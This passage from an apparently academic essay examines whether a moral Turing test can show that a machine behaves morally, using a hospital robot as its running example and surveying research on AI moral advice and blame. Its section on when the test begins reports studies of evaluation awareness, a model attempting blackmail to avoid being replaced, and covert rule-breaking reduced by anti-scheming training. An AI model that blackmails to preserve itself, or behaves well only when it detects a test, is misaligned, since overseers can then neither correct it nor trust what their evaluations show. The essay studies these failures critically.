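The effect on preference is harder to interpret. With the original answers, participants agreed more with humans on the non-moral questions (d = 0.58, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations) and more with the models on the personal dilemmas (d = 0.49). The rewritten answers had no such advantage on personal dilemmas, which Garcia and colleagues take as a sign that linguistic quality affects agreement. But the original davinci-002 answers had no significant advantage there either. Only the davinci-003 answers did, and those were not rewritten. Neither length nor typos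 predicted whether participants agreed with an answer.

The content of an answer seems to have mattered more. Participants tended to disagree with justifications that contained words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", and to agree with those that contained "murder". This pattern partly reflects the type of dilemma rather than a preference for one style of reasoning, because talk of saving lives is common in answers to the personal dilemmas, where people endorse the proposed act least.

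Style clearly helps judges to recognize a machine, but the evidence that it makes them prefer one is weaker. The small lead in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues fits the idea that style explains much of GPT-4's success with Aharoni's judges. It also fits the simpler explanation that Appiah gives better advice than undergraduates do. An experiment could separate these explanations by having GPT-4 rewrite the students' arguments and asking judges to compare the two versions.

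### Knowing the source

Most of these judges did not know what they were reading, whereas people who consult a chatbot usually do. Meincke and colleagues assigned their participants at random to three groups to see what difference this makes:

| What the participants saw | How often they chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma, with no advice | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, labelled | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, unlabelled | 53.7% |

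The last two groups read the same advice and answered the same question, so the label reduced the preference for GPT-4 by about seven percentage points. The jump from 27 to 47 per cent is less informative because participants who saw no advice said whom they would rather consult, while the others said which advice was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this change of question may explain part of the difference. In four of the 20 dilemmas, seeing the advice made people less likely to choose the AI. In these less emotional cases, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, Appiah had given clear instructions, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

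Garcia and colleagues found what looks like a similar bias. Participants agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whoever had written them (d between 0.31 and 0.67, depending on the kind of question). In personal dilemmas, they often preferred the machine's answer but credited it to a human. Garcia and colleagues explain this as favoritism towards one's own group. But the participants formed these beliefs themselves, and may have attributed answers to a machine because they disliked them. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by telling a randomly chosen group the true source of each piece of advice, so their figure of seven points is the better estimate of a label's effect.

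An AI label can lower trust in an adviser without making the advice less persuasive. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants advice on everyday conflicts between self-interest and altruism. A language model wrote all of it, but some participants thought it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, yet the advice changed people's minds equally under either label. In a second experiment, participants first received either sensible or irrelevant advice from a model, and this did not affect how persuasive the model was afterwards.

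Their third experiment varied the reasons. The model defended its recommendation with good reasons, with none, or with absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons at all, although absurd reasons may have put them off. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) fits this picture. Participants received advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, from either "ChatGPT" or a "moral advisor", with or without an argument. Those who followed it rated it as about equally ethical in all four conditions, with average scores between 65.5 and 67.3. (This leaves out everybody who rejected the advice, so it cannot show whether the label or the argument made people more likely to follow it.)

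If people accept a recommendation without reasons about as readily as one with good reasons, their acceptance is weak evidence that the reasons are good. The nurse at the beginning of this section might well follow any reply that was not ridiculous.

### Whether the answers are right

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares moral competence with mathematical competence. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Judges who shared that belief would mark those mistakes correct.

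Moral answers are harder to check than mathematical ones because it is often unclear what to check them against. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program by the Andersons that learned from one ethicist's verdicts to give moral guidance on medical cases. It needed a definite verdict on every case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories. Marking GPT-4o's advice against Appiah's would have a similar limitation, because it would measure only agreement with Appiah.

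Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. If a system gives conflicting answers to two questions that describe the same situation in different words, at least one answer must be wrong, whichever moral theory is true. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models are unreliable. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports on another study in which models favored inaction over action and said "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically identical.

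Nobody could discover this by rating a single passage, however carefully. A model can even give different answers to exactly the same question. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of asking two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, and as many times whether to push the man off the footbridge:

| Model and question | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
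|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lever | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| o1-mini, lever | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, push | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, push | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Aharoni and colleagues kept the first answer that GPT-4 gave to each question. If researchers did the same with GPT-4o and the lever question, the judges would read, by chance, a defense of pulling the lever, a defense of leaving it alone, or a discussion of how hard the choice is. The judges might admire any of the three, but researchers could not learn from their ratings that GPT-4o also gives the other two answers, and could not use those ratings to assess o1-mini.

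Ratings are much better evidence about the people who give them than about the advice they rate. A hospital could learn much from experiments like these about whether its nurses would accept a chatbot's advice, and whether labelling it as a chatbot's would put them off. To find out whether the advice was sound, the hospital would have to ask the chatbot the same question many times in different wordings, look for contradictions, and have people who understand the case examine its reasons. These checks would still cover only what the chatbot writes, not what it does.

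## Four objections to judging moral performance by imitation

Suppose the hospital runs its moral Turing test as well as anyone could, with thousands of trials, a limit set in advance on how detectable the robot may be, and judges who know about nursing. Even if the robot passed, Arnold and Scheutz would not want it to work alone on that basis. They object to imitation itself as a standard, so better statistics would not address their concern.

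The four objections are that a machine can pass by deception, that its outputs do not reveal the reasoning behind them, that the tests separate reasons from actions, and that a machine may have different duties from a human. Some of these apply only to tests in which the judges must not know which player is the machine, and the hospital can avoid them by telling the judges. The others apply to every test that relies on outputs, including the Andersons' exam, in which nobody hides anything.

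### Deception

Turing expected that a machine could give itself away by being too good at arithmetic, so a machine built for his game would make deliberate mistakes. In a moral Turing test, an interrogator might ask the robot whether its back hurts after a long shift. If it tells the truth, it fails. In steps, the argument from deception goes like this:

1. A machine passes if judges cannot tell that it is a machine.
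2. It therefore does better the more it misleads them about what it is.
3. Honesty about what one is, especially towards people who will depend on one, is part of behaving morally.
4. So the test rewards a moral failing.

A defender of the test can answer that the second step overlooks the researchers' role in the concealment. When judges read descriptions of actions, the researchers remove the identifying details, and the machine need not say anything false. In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4 never claimed to be a philosophy student. The researchers didn't tell the judges where the passages came from, much as doctors in a drug trial don't tell patients which pill is the placebo. Even in conversation, the interrogator has agreed to the game and knows that one of the players is a machine.

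This answer works for the test itself but not for the training that precedes it. A developer who trains a robot to pass the conversational test will have a robot that is good at pretending to have a sore back. Nothing confines that skill to the test, and the patients on the ward never agreed to play a game. The objection therefore succeeds against the conversational test as a goal for designers. It has little force against the cMTT, where being recognized doesn't count against the machine, and none against the ethicists' exam.

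Arnold and Scheutz also argue that evidence of good character builds up differently from evidence of thinking. In Turing's game, each sensible answer adds to the case that the player can think, and one silly remark after an hour of good conversation doesn't undo it. But if a nurse with twenty years of excellent service steals morphine from a dying patient, that one act can outweigh her good record as evidence of her character.

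A simple calculation shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Say the hospital thinks it equally likely that the robot is sound or that it has a hidden defect. A defective robot abandons someone in one emergency out of a hundred, and a sound one does so in one out of a million. After n emergencies without a failure, the probability that the robot is sound is approximately

P(sound) = 1 / (1 + 0.99ⁿ).

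After 100 emergencies without a failure, this probability is 73 per cent. If the robot then abandons a child, the probability falls to about 0.03 per cent, and the hospital would need more than 800 further emergencies without a failure to return to even odds.

Turing wanted to know whether a machine was capable of something, which a few good performances can establish. The hospital wants to know whether the robot is reliable, and a single failure can be very strong evidence that it isn't. This difference has less to do with morality than Arnold and Scheutz suggest, since the same is true of bridges. A test that fails a machine for any single serious wrong already accounts for the weight of one failure. The argument therefore applies to every output test, but mainly as another reason not to rely on averages.

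Verification does have one advantage after the failure. If engineers can trace the abandonment to a camera that mistook the child for laundry, they can replace the camera and explain why the old record is still informative. If the robot is a black box, the hospital can do little except wait for the 800 emergencies without a failure.

### When the test begins

The third part of the deception argument is about timing. Turing's game starts when the interrogator types the first question. It is harder to say when a moral test starts, because the robot has duties to its patient whether or not anyone is assessing it. If it behaves well only during assessment, the assessment is worthless. In the calculation above, a defect that never shows up during tests would change 0.99 to 1, and the probability that the robot is sound would stay at 50 per cent however many tests it passed.

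A machine can behave better in a test than in use without intending to deceive anyone. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. The cars passed, but on the road they emitted far more pollution than the law allowed.

Researchers have since measured something similar in language models, which they call evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning there was an 83 per cent chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5,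 and the human baseline was 0.92. Since the researchers put the question to the models directly, these scores don't measure how often a model would consider it unprompted or act on the answer.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested how models behave in a fictional company. In one scenario, a model with access to email learned that an executive was about to replace it and came across compromising information about him. One variation told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was a test. The gap is very large, but the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into, so something else in a run may have led it both to blackmail the executive and to describe the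 situation as real.

Schoen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about causes in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. They found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert behavior, and that its absence increased it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory, and the 0.4 per cent figure can't be used to work out how much. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates do not carry over to their successors.

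The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognize. The hospital could even judge the robot on a random sample of its real work, leaving no test to recognize. That would answer the objection for ordinary days, but the emergencies the hospital worries about most are rare, so it would have to stage them. This would deceive the robot's colleagues and perhaps its patients, which Arnold and Scheutz could fairly count as a further drawback.

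Labelling the robot's answers as a robot's makes no difference here, because the problem depends on whether the robot can detect that it is being tested. The problem therefore affects every output test that differs noticeably from real use. An inspector with access to the Volkswagen code could have found the routine that detected emissions tests. Whether anyone can do the same for a language model depends partly on whether its written reasoning reflects what produced its behavior.

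### One output, many processes

Four robots could all stop for the injured child in every staged emergency, but for different reasons. The first responds to the injury. The second stops for anything small and red, such as a bleeding child. The third stops because a person with a clipboard is standing nearby. The fourth stops because its software estimates that an abandoned child would cost the hospital more in damages than a late patient. Judges who read accounts of the emergencies would give all four the same marks. Later, the second robot would ignore a child who had a concussion but wasn't bleeding, the third would pass any child it met at night when no one with a clipboard was nearby, and the fourth would leave a child whose family seemed unlikely to sue.

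Arnold and Scheutz's second objection is that imitation tests cannot distinguish between robots that produce the same outputs through different processes. A hospital wants to know what its robot will do in situations that nobody has staged, which depends on the process that produces the robot's behavior. But the judges see only the outputs, and any set of outputs is compatible with many processes, some good and some bad. So the hospital cannot learn from a pass how its robot will act in those situations.

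The number of compatible processes is enormous. With thirty yes-or-no facts, a rule for stopping has to say "stop" or "carry on" in each of 2³⁰ situations. Staging 1,000 of them settles 1,000 of these entries and leaves the rest open. The number of rules that fit the results perfectly is therefore

2^(2³⁰ − 1,000),

which has more than 300 million digits.

This number would not alarm a statistician. Most of these rules are absurd patchworks that no engineer would write and that training would be unlikely to produce. More importantly, the hospital can sometimes make predictions without knowing which rule the robot follows. A clean record on a random sample of real cases puts the same limit on the failure rate whether the robot is trying to prevent injuries or lawsuits.

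The hospital could also choose better test cases. It could stage an emergency with a concussed child and no blood, put a red laundry bag in the corridor, and send the person with the clipboard home. Each change would rule out one of the bad robots. Oh and Demberg took the same approach with language models by relabelling the cases.

Both replies are good but limited. A random sample is a poor guide to a different ward or to very rare failures, and the contrasts only rule out processes that somebody has thought of. The hospital may not need to know how the robot decides for routine work in stable conditions, but it needs to know much more if it wants to rely on the robot in a rare emergency or a new building. This objection applies to every output test, and dropping the disguise does not weaken it.

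Arnold and Scheutz worry that a machine will pass without adequate reasoning, but Bernd Carsten Stahl had argued earlier, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), that a machine without understanding would fail. He defined information as data with meaning, and thought that computers only processed data. Any real situation contains endless facts, and he saw no algorithm for deciding in advance which matter morally. People can decide because they have bodies, grow up among other people and learn moral language by taking part in moral life. Stahl concluded that a computer without such a background could not converse about morality well enough to pass.

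He tried to give computers every advantage. He considered only theories on which moral statements can be true or false, since these seem to suit a machine that applies rules to facts. He also limited his claim to the computers of his time and conceded that a machine able to pass the ordinary Turing test could probably pass the moral one.

Language models have made this argument look much weaker. Aharoni's experiment did not refute him, because the judges usually recognized GPT-4 and could not question it. But nothing suggests that they recognized it because it misunderstood what is wrong with robbery. Either a system can acquire the relevant kind of meaning from text, without a body or a childhood, or it can talk convincingly about morality without that meaning. The second possibility would support Arnold and Scheutz, because a convincing conversation would then be poor evidence of understanding.

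### Reasons without actions, actions without reasons

Stahl uses the example "I push an old lady from the sidewalk onto the street" to show that a judge cannot tell from a bare description whether an act was good or bad. The push may have saved her from a reckless skater, she may have asked for it, or it may have been an attempt to kill her with a passing truck.

This is a problem for the cMTT. The conversational test has the opposite problem, since the judges hear the machine's reasons but never find out what it does. Arnold and Scheutz's third objection is that moral judgment needs both the action and the reasons. To assess the robot in the corridor, the hospital has to know that it stopped beside the child and why. The description would be the same if the robot had stopped because its battery was low.

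Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, make the first half of this point by distinguishing between attributing morality to an action and performing it. Someone who never helps anyone can still say correctly that it was good of X to help Y. The conversational test measures only this skill at attributing morality. Stahl had similarly thought passing would show that a computer could convince an observer of its ability to reason about morality, but would reveal little about how it behaved. He also doubted that all humans would pass, because some decent people argue badly.

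Thomas and Hussain also use the distinction to object to the version with described actions, arguing that a description of an action is not an action. This objection is less convincing. In their account, the interrogator gives the machine descriptions and asks it to attribute morality to them, but in the version that Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed, the machine has already acted and the interrogator reads about what it did. A court that relies on witnesses also works from descriptions, but it is still judging what the defendant did. The objection fits Aharoni's experiment much better, because GPT-4 only commented there on what other people had done.

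The hospital could supply what is missing by giving the judges a full account of the emergency, including the robot's actions, what its sensors detected, and the explanation it gave afterwards. The objection therefore shows that two particular tests are incomplete, but it doesn't show that judging outputs is hopeless.

Concealing the robot's identity conflicts with giving judges the facts they need. Suppose an agent walks into a smoke-filled room to fetch a patient. This took courage if the agent was a nurse, but it was routine work for a robot that doesn't breathe. Researchers who remove every detail that might identify the robot will also remove such facts, but if they leave the details in, everyone will know which agent is the robot. A hospital assessing the robot would do better to include the facts and not try to conceal its identity.

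Even then, the explanation is another output. A robot that stopped because of its battery might still speak movingly about how vulnerable children are. Judges could tell that the speech was consistent with the action, but not whether the concern it expressed had caused the action. The repair therefore answers the third objection but is open to the second.

### A test that never ends

Arnold and Scheutz consider applying Harnad's total Turing test to morals, which would assess a machine's reasons and actions together. They think the test would no longer be distinct from ordinary action.

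Their reason is clearest in comparison with a driving test. An examiner can judge a learner in forty minutes on selected roads because driving is a limited skill and the examiner can stop the car. Moral conduct is much broader, and includes how the robot treats a rude patient, what it does with things it overhears, and whether it admits its mistakes. To see all this, the judges would have to let it deal with real people whose interests are at stake. But then the robot would already be working on the ward. Nothing would separate the test from the job, and the judges would be the same people the robot could help or harm. If it left a child on the floor, people would want to know why it happened, who was responsible and how to prevent it next time, not just that the robot had failed a test.

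Hospitals test student nurses on the job. The students treat real patients under supervision and take on harder tasks as they improve, until someone signs them off as competent. A robot could go through something similar, with a nurse nearby who can stop it. So the claim that testing and ordinary action cannot overlap is too strong. However, a student nurse's supervisor watches what the student does, asks for reasons, and intervenes when the answers worry her, rather than trying to work out whether the student is human.

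Requiring the robot to be indistinguishable from a human serves no purpose in such an arrangement. It would even do harm, because a robot on wheels would fail immediately for reasons unrelated to morality. Arnold and Scheutz are right that the total test is no longer an imitation test once people apply it to moral conduct. It becomes supervised practice, which hospitals have good reasons to use under either standard.

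### Different abilities and different duties

The fourth objection is to using human performance as the standard. Arnold and Scheutz conclude that a machine can pass the cMTT while performing worse than it is able to. Suppose a robot has a thermal camera that can reveal a dangerous fever from across a room, where no nurse could notice it. If the robot ignores the camera, it still does as well as the nurses and passes, although it leaves patients without help it could easily have given.

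The hospital can raise the pass mark, as Gerdes and Øhrstrøm did, but a robot that does better than a nurse may still fall short of what it could do. To set the standard at the robot's best, somebody has to know what its camera can detect and what its software could do with the result. Judges won't learn this by comparing the robot's outputs with people's. So the objection applies, in a milder form, to any output test that uses human conduct as its benchmark, whether or not the machine is disguised. It would not apply to an exam whose questions took the camera into account.

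A machine might also owe people something different. Arnold and Scheutz could support this idea with an experiment they both worked on. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first comparison of people's moral judgments about humans and robots in the same situation. A repairman or an advanced repair robot sees a runaway train in a coal mine that will kill four miners unless the agent switches it to a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Across two online experiments with 316 participants, people had a stronger expectation that the robot would sacrifice the one miner than that the human would, and they blamed the robot more if it didn't.

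If that is right, a blind test has a serious flaw. A robot that imitates a cautious human and leaves the switch alone would satisfy judges who thought it was human, and then attract more blame when people learned it was a robot.

The later evidence supports only part of the finding. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, separated two kinds of judgment. A norm judgment concerns what an agent may or should do, and people can make it before the agent acts. A blame judgment comes afterwards and also takes into account the agent's reasons and whether it could have acted otherwise. They ran one experiment in Japan with the original story and another in both countries with a more gruesome version, in which the agent can stop the train by opening a chute through which a worker will fall to his death. They also reanalyzed data from the first experiment of 2015. The table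 gives the share of participants who considered the sacrifice permissible:

| Participants and story | For a robot | For a human |
|---|---|---|
| US, switch (2015 data) | 73.5% | 65.4% |
| Japan, switch | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| US, chute | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| Japan, chute | 50.6% | 39.7% |

Neither American difference is statistically significant, and the second is slightly in the opposite direction. Komatsu and colleagues add that unpublished American replications of the 2015 study found the norms for humans and robots indistinguishable. In a review from the same year, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) concluded that people impose the same norms on both. Two of the researchers who made the original claim had thus largely withdrawn the part about norms, at least for this kind of dilemma. The Japanese participants did distinguish between robots and humans, by about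 ten percentage points in each story.

The difference in blame has held up better. In the chute story, participants in the two countries together gave the following average amounts of blame, on a slider that ran from none to the most possible:

| What the agent did | Blame for the robot | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chute | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| Left it closed | 23.7 | 14.3 |

People blamed the robot about nine points more than the human for doing nothing, but blamed the two about equally for acting. The gap for doing nothing was not significant among the Americans alone. But among participants who had said opening the chute was permissible, the gap was just under 17 points in both countries.

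An even more striking pattern has recurred less consistently. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports three studies in which people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed humans more for acting. In the table above, people blamed both agents more for acting. In both sets of results, people blamed robots more than humans for doing nothing.

These averages also leave out many people who reject the comparison. In the chute experiment, 25 per cent of the Americans and 19 per cent of the Japanese who read about a robot said things like "it's just a robot" or blamed its designers instead. Komatsu and colleagues excluded them from the analysis of blame. Differences between the samples also weaken the country comparison, because the Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21 and the Americans were online workers with an average age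 of 37.

Other stories give different results. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, on rescues in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favorably for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident, so they did not simply want robots to save the most lives. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard in such a case. Contrary to the 2015 study, participants in an experiment described in PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* judged an AI's decision to act in the trolley dilemma as less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on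 whether it was a human or a machine.

These results fit the view that people's expectations depend on the particular decision, and they contain no single "robot norm" for a designer to follow. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes two examples relevant to the hospital. People accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force, but not a machine's, even when the circumstances and consequences are identical. Yet they allow both human and machine nurses to disobey an order that would violate a patient's autonomy.

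Surveys also cannot prove the argument from different duties, because people may expect a robot to do something it has no duty to do. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people may blame a robot more than a human for not intervening because they find it easier to imagine how the decision felt to a human than how a robot reached it. In that case, the extra blame would come from unfamiliarity with robots, not from a special duty to intervene, and explaining clearly how the robot decided might reduce it.

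The argument still succeeds as an objection to disguising the robot. If people apply different norms to robots for even one decision, such as forced medication, then judges who don't know which agent is the robot cannot apply the right norms. The hospital can solve this by labelling the accounts. The judges could then consistently approve of the nurse who medicated a patient by force and condemn the robot that did the same.

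## Whether machines may be held to a stricter standard than people

A judge who knows which account is the robot's can apply the right norms to it, but she can also judge the robot more harshly than the nurse merely because it is a robot. Hospitals hire nurses based on references, an interview and some months of supervised work. They don't examine a nurse's brain to find out why she stops for injured children, and they wouldn't learn much if they did. Anyone who accepts this but wants engineers to inspect the robot's internal workings before it may work alone should be able to justify the difference.

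Behind this demand is an old argument about how anyone knows other minds. Its moral version goes like this:

1. The evidence that another person acts morally is what that person says and does.
2. People are right to treat this as good evidence.
3. A machine could provide evidence of the same kind.
4. Evidence of the same kind should count equally unless the cases differ in some relevant way.
5. So anyone who credits people with moral conduct, but refuses to credit such a machine, has to point to a relevant difference.

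Moor made a similar argument about thinking in 1976, as Proudfoot (2020) recounts in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*. He justified his belief that other people think by saying that it was part of a theory that explains what they do, and he saw no reason why he could not come to know by the same reasoning that a computer thinks.

The argument only shifts the burden of proof, and it leaves open what status the machine is being granted. A hospital could be asking whether the robot is a moral agent or whether it may work on the ward, and the answers can differ. Most adults are moral agents, but few should have access to a hospital's morphine. Hospitals also trust elevators to carry patients, although elevators are not moral agents.

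### Bohn, Proudfoot and false positives

Einar Duenger Bohn, a philosopher at the University of Agder in Norway, asks whether an artificial intelligence can act morally. In 2024, he defended the moral Turing test as a "good sufficiency test" for this, meaning that passing is enough to show that a machine acts morally, but failing does not show that it doesn't. This position answers several complaints about the test. A robot will fail if it reveals that it is a machine by always remembering to explain itself to a patient, or by admitting that it cannot have a backache, but these failures do not show whether it acts morally.

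Antipov (2025), in *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*, takes "acting morally" here to mean having enough autonomy to choose an action that counts as moral, which would make it a claim about moral agency and probably not about consciousness. In the University of Agder's *skeptical about conscious machines*, Bohn compares artificial consciousness to a great actor playing Hamlet, who does not become Hamlet. A critic could use the comparison to argue that a machine that passes the Moral Turing Test is only playing a moral agent. One possible answer is that some acts are real even when an actor performs them, as when an actor playing a generous man gives away his own money.

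A sufficiency test can afford to fail many machines that deserve to pass, but it cannot afford to pass many that don't. Imagine a hundred candidate robots, of which twenty act morally in whatever sense the test is meant to detect:

| Share of the 20 that pass | Share of the other 80 that pass | Chance that a robot that passes is one of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 30% | 10% | 43% |
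| 60% | 1% | 94% |
| 30% | 1% | 88% |

A pass is informative if the test passes only 1 per cent of the robots that should fail, even if it also rejects most of the robots that should pass. If it passes 10 per cent of the robots that should fail, a pass justifies little.

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, replied to Bohn the same year in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*. According to Antipov, she objected that the test is vulnerable to this sort of error because a machine could pass thanks to a cunning programmer or a gullible judge. People can fool gullible judges too, as confidence tricksters do. The cunning programmer is the more serious problem, because a developer who knows the test can keep revising a machine until it passes and then sell a thousand copies. Thomas and Hussain's complaint that talking about morality is not acting morally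 also bears on Bohn's claim, at least for the conversational version of the test.

Bohn answered Proudfoot in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). According to Antipov, this reply holds that the test concerns artificial rather than natural morality. Antipov explains artificial morality as human morality reduced to machine-readable code. On this view, a pass is easier to believe because less follows from it. But the reply loses much of the appeal of the argument from other minds, which was that the robot and the nurse would get the same credit for the same evidence. Antipov's explanation also fits a robot with written rules much better than a language model, whose morality nobody wrote down as code.

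Antipov concludes that a moral Turing test (MTT) can demonstrate that a system is ethically safe but cannot prove that it is a moral agent. The first claim is too strong, because some machines behave better when they detect a test. If anything, the test is better suited to the question of agency, because a few good performances can show that a machine is capable of something. Even that is disputable, since *When is any agent a moral agent?* defines moral agency by whether an agent can appropriately be held responsible for its actions and their consequences, and proposes an alternative to a litmus test such as the MTT. If that definition is right, the ward would have to ask what holding the robot responsible would mean, and a transcript of its conversation could not answer that.

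### Whether "moral" could work like "red"

Proudfoot has an independent reason for keeping Turing's test apart from the moral one. She doesn't think Turing was testing behavior. On the usual, behaviorist reading, a machine that behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Moor more cautiously treats the behavior as evidence of what goes on inside the machine. Proudfoot argues that neither reading explains the design of the game, which measures how the interrogator responds. If Turing had wanted to measure the machine's performance, he could have given it a series of problems to solve, with no human rival and no deception.

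Her evidence comes largely from a 1948 report by Turing, which has a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". There he claimed that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He then described an early version of his game. One man plays chess from another room against either a second man or a set of written rules, which a third man works through with pencil and paper. Turing had tried something like this, and thought the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he had.

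Philosophers today would call such a concept response-dependent. The standard example is color. On a response-dependent account, a tomato is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal light. *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) gives a similar criterion for machines, in which a computer thinks if an average interrogator, in a real imitation game with no limits on the topic, finds that it appears intelligent.

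The interrogator must be average because an expert on machines would respond differently. The topic must be open because a chess program could do well if chess were the only topic. The game must take place in the actual world because an imaginary machine, impossibly large, could pass by storing a reply for every conversation. The criterion uses "if" without "only if" because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail.

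The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* gives this as one of three interpretations, and it makes the gullible judge less of a problem. If being red consists in looking red to normal people in normal light, those people cannot all be wrong about whether the tomato is red.

"Moral" might work this way too, so that a machine acts morally if its conduct appears moral to an average judge in the game. Proudfoot lists goodness among the usual examples of response-dependent concepts, so the idea is not far-fetched, but choosing the judges is difficult. In *Deceptive Appearances* (2020), the philosopher Michael Wheeler relays a warning that if the proper judges are simply those who judge correctly, the formula is true but trivial.

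Using average judges avoids that problem but creates another. In 1950 many doctors and nurses thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. Judged by the average standards of that time, a robot that lied to dying patients would have been acting morally. Some philosophers would accept this consequence, but a hospital looking for a standard probably wouldn't.

The conditions for judging are also a problem. People judge colors best in good light, and the moral equivalent of good light is presumably knowledge of the facts, including why the agent acted. The judge in Turing's game lacks some of those facts. If "moral" is response-dependent, the right conditions for judging the robot would probably include an account of how it reached its decision, so the theory would support examining the machine's inner workings.

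Wheeler agrees with Proudfoot that Turing's concept of intelligence was response-dependent, but disagrees about which kind of response-dependence Turing had in mind. On what Wheeler calls the transparency model, roughly, the responses reveal all there is to the property. He thinks Turing's view fits a reference-fixing model, on which responses help to settle which property a word refers to. For example, people first picked gold out by its look and weight, and chemists later discovered what it is, so something can look like gold to everyone and still be pyrite. If "moral" worked like that, the judges' approval would be good initial evidence about the robot, but someone would still have to check whether the robot had the property the word refers to.

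Other remarks by Turing fit badly with verification. He thought people who can explain and predict a thing's behavior feel little temptation to see intelligence in it. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, they regard the result as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

Proudfoot finds a similar view of free will in Turing's writings. On this view, a computer acts freely if the ordinary people teaching it to generalize from experience see it as the origin of its own actions. Turing said that teachers should be pleased when a learning machine surprises them, much as they are when a pupil does.

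Ward staff do not want their robot to surprise them. The robot with four published rules, whose every move the staff can foresee, would look least like a free or intelligent agent, but it might also be the easiest to use safely, provided someone fixed the first rule. If agency depends partly on how a machine strikes people, the machine that best meets the verification standard may be the one they are least inclined to call an agent.

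### Fair play

One can ask for equal treatment without asking for imitation. In *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, Estrada (2017) traces this idea to a lecture Turing gave in 1947. Turing was answering critics who cited a mathematical result that, for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine built for this purpose must sometimes fail to give an answer, whereas a mathematician, the critics said, would search for new methods until he found one. Turing replied that mathematicians also make blunders when they try new methods, and that people overlook these blunders and give them another chance but would probably show a machine no mercy. He said that "fair play must be given to the machine". He also noted that mathematicians have had years of training, and thought that a machine should have contact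 with people so it could adapt to their standards.

Estrada thinks the purpose of Turing's game was to filter out prejudice, though most readers take it to require that a machine perform like a human. A machine passes his fair-play version of the test when it meets the standards that people already use to judge humans at the same task. People who talk to a nurse about a patient don't usually wonder whether she is only imitating someone who cares. Under fair play, raising that suspicion only about a robot doing the same job could amount to changing the standard, and so could a hostile cross-examination that no sensible human would survive.

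Arnold and Scheutz's objection to imitation does not apply to this version, because the robot need not resemble anybody. Estrada is concerned with value alignment, which means designing machines that conform to human values. He treats agency as a separate question and accepts that a well-aligned machine might be a mere automaton.

To assess a robot fairly, by the same standard of conduct as its student nurses, the hospital would have to give it a different test. The form it uses for the students is a reasonable starting point, but it was written for people. It doesn't test whether they can tell a child from a bag of laundry, because every applicant can. A robot could get full marks on the form and still roll past a child it failed to recognize.

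Estrada writes that people might reasonably expect more of driverless vehicles than of human drivers, and that a departure from fair play is not necessarily unethical. It does show that people are using several standards for one task without a consistent framework. His principle therefore leads to much the same conclusion as the argument from other minds, which is that a hospital may treat the robot differently if the hospital can give a reason.

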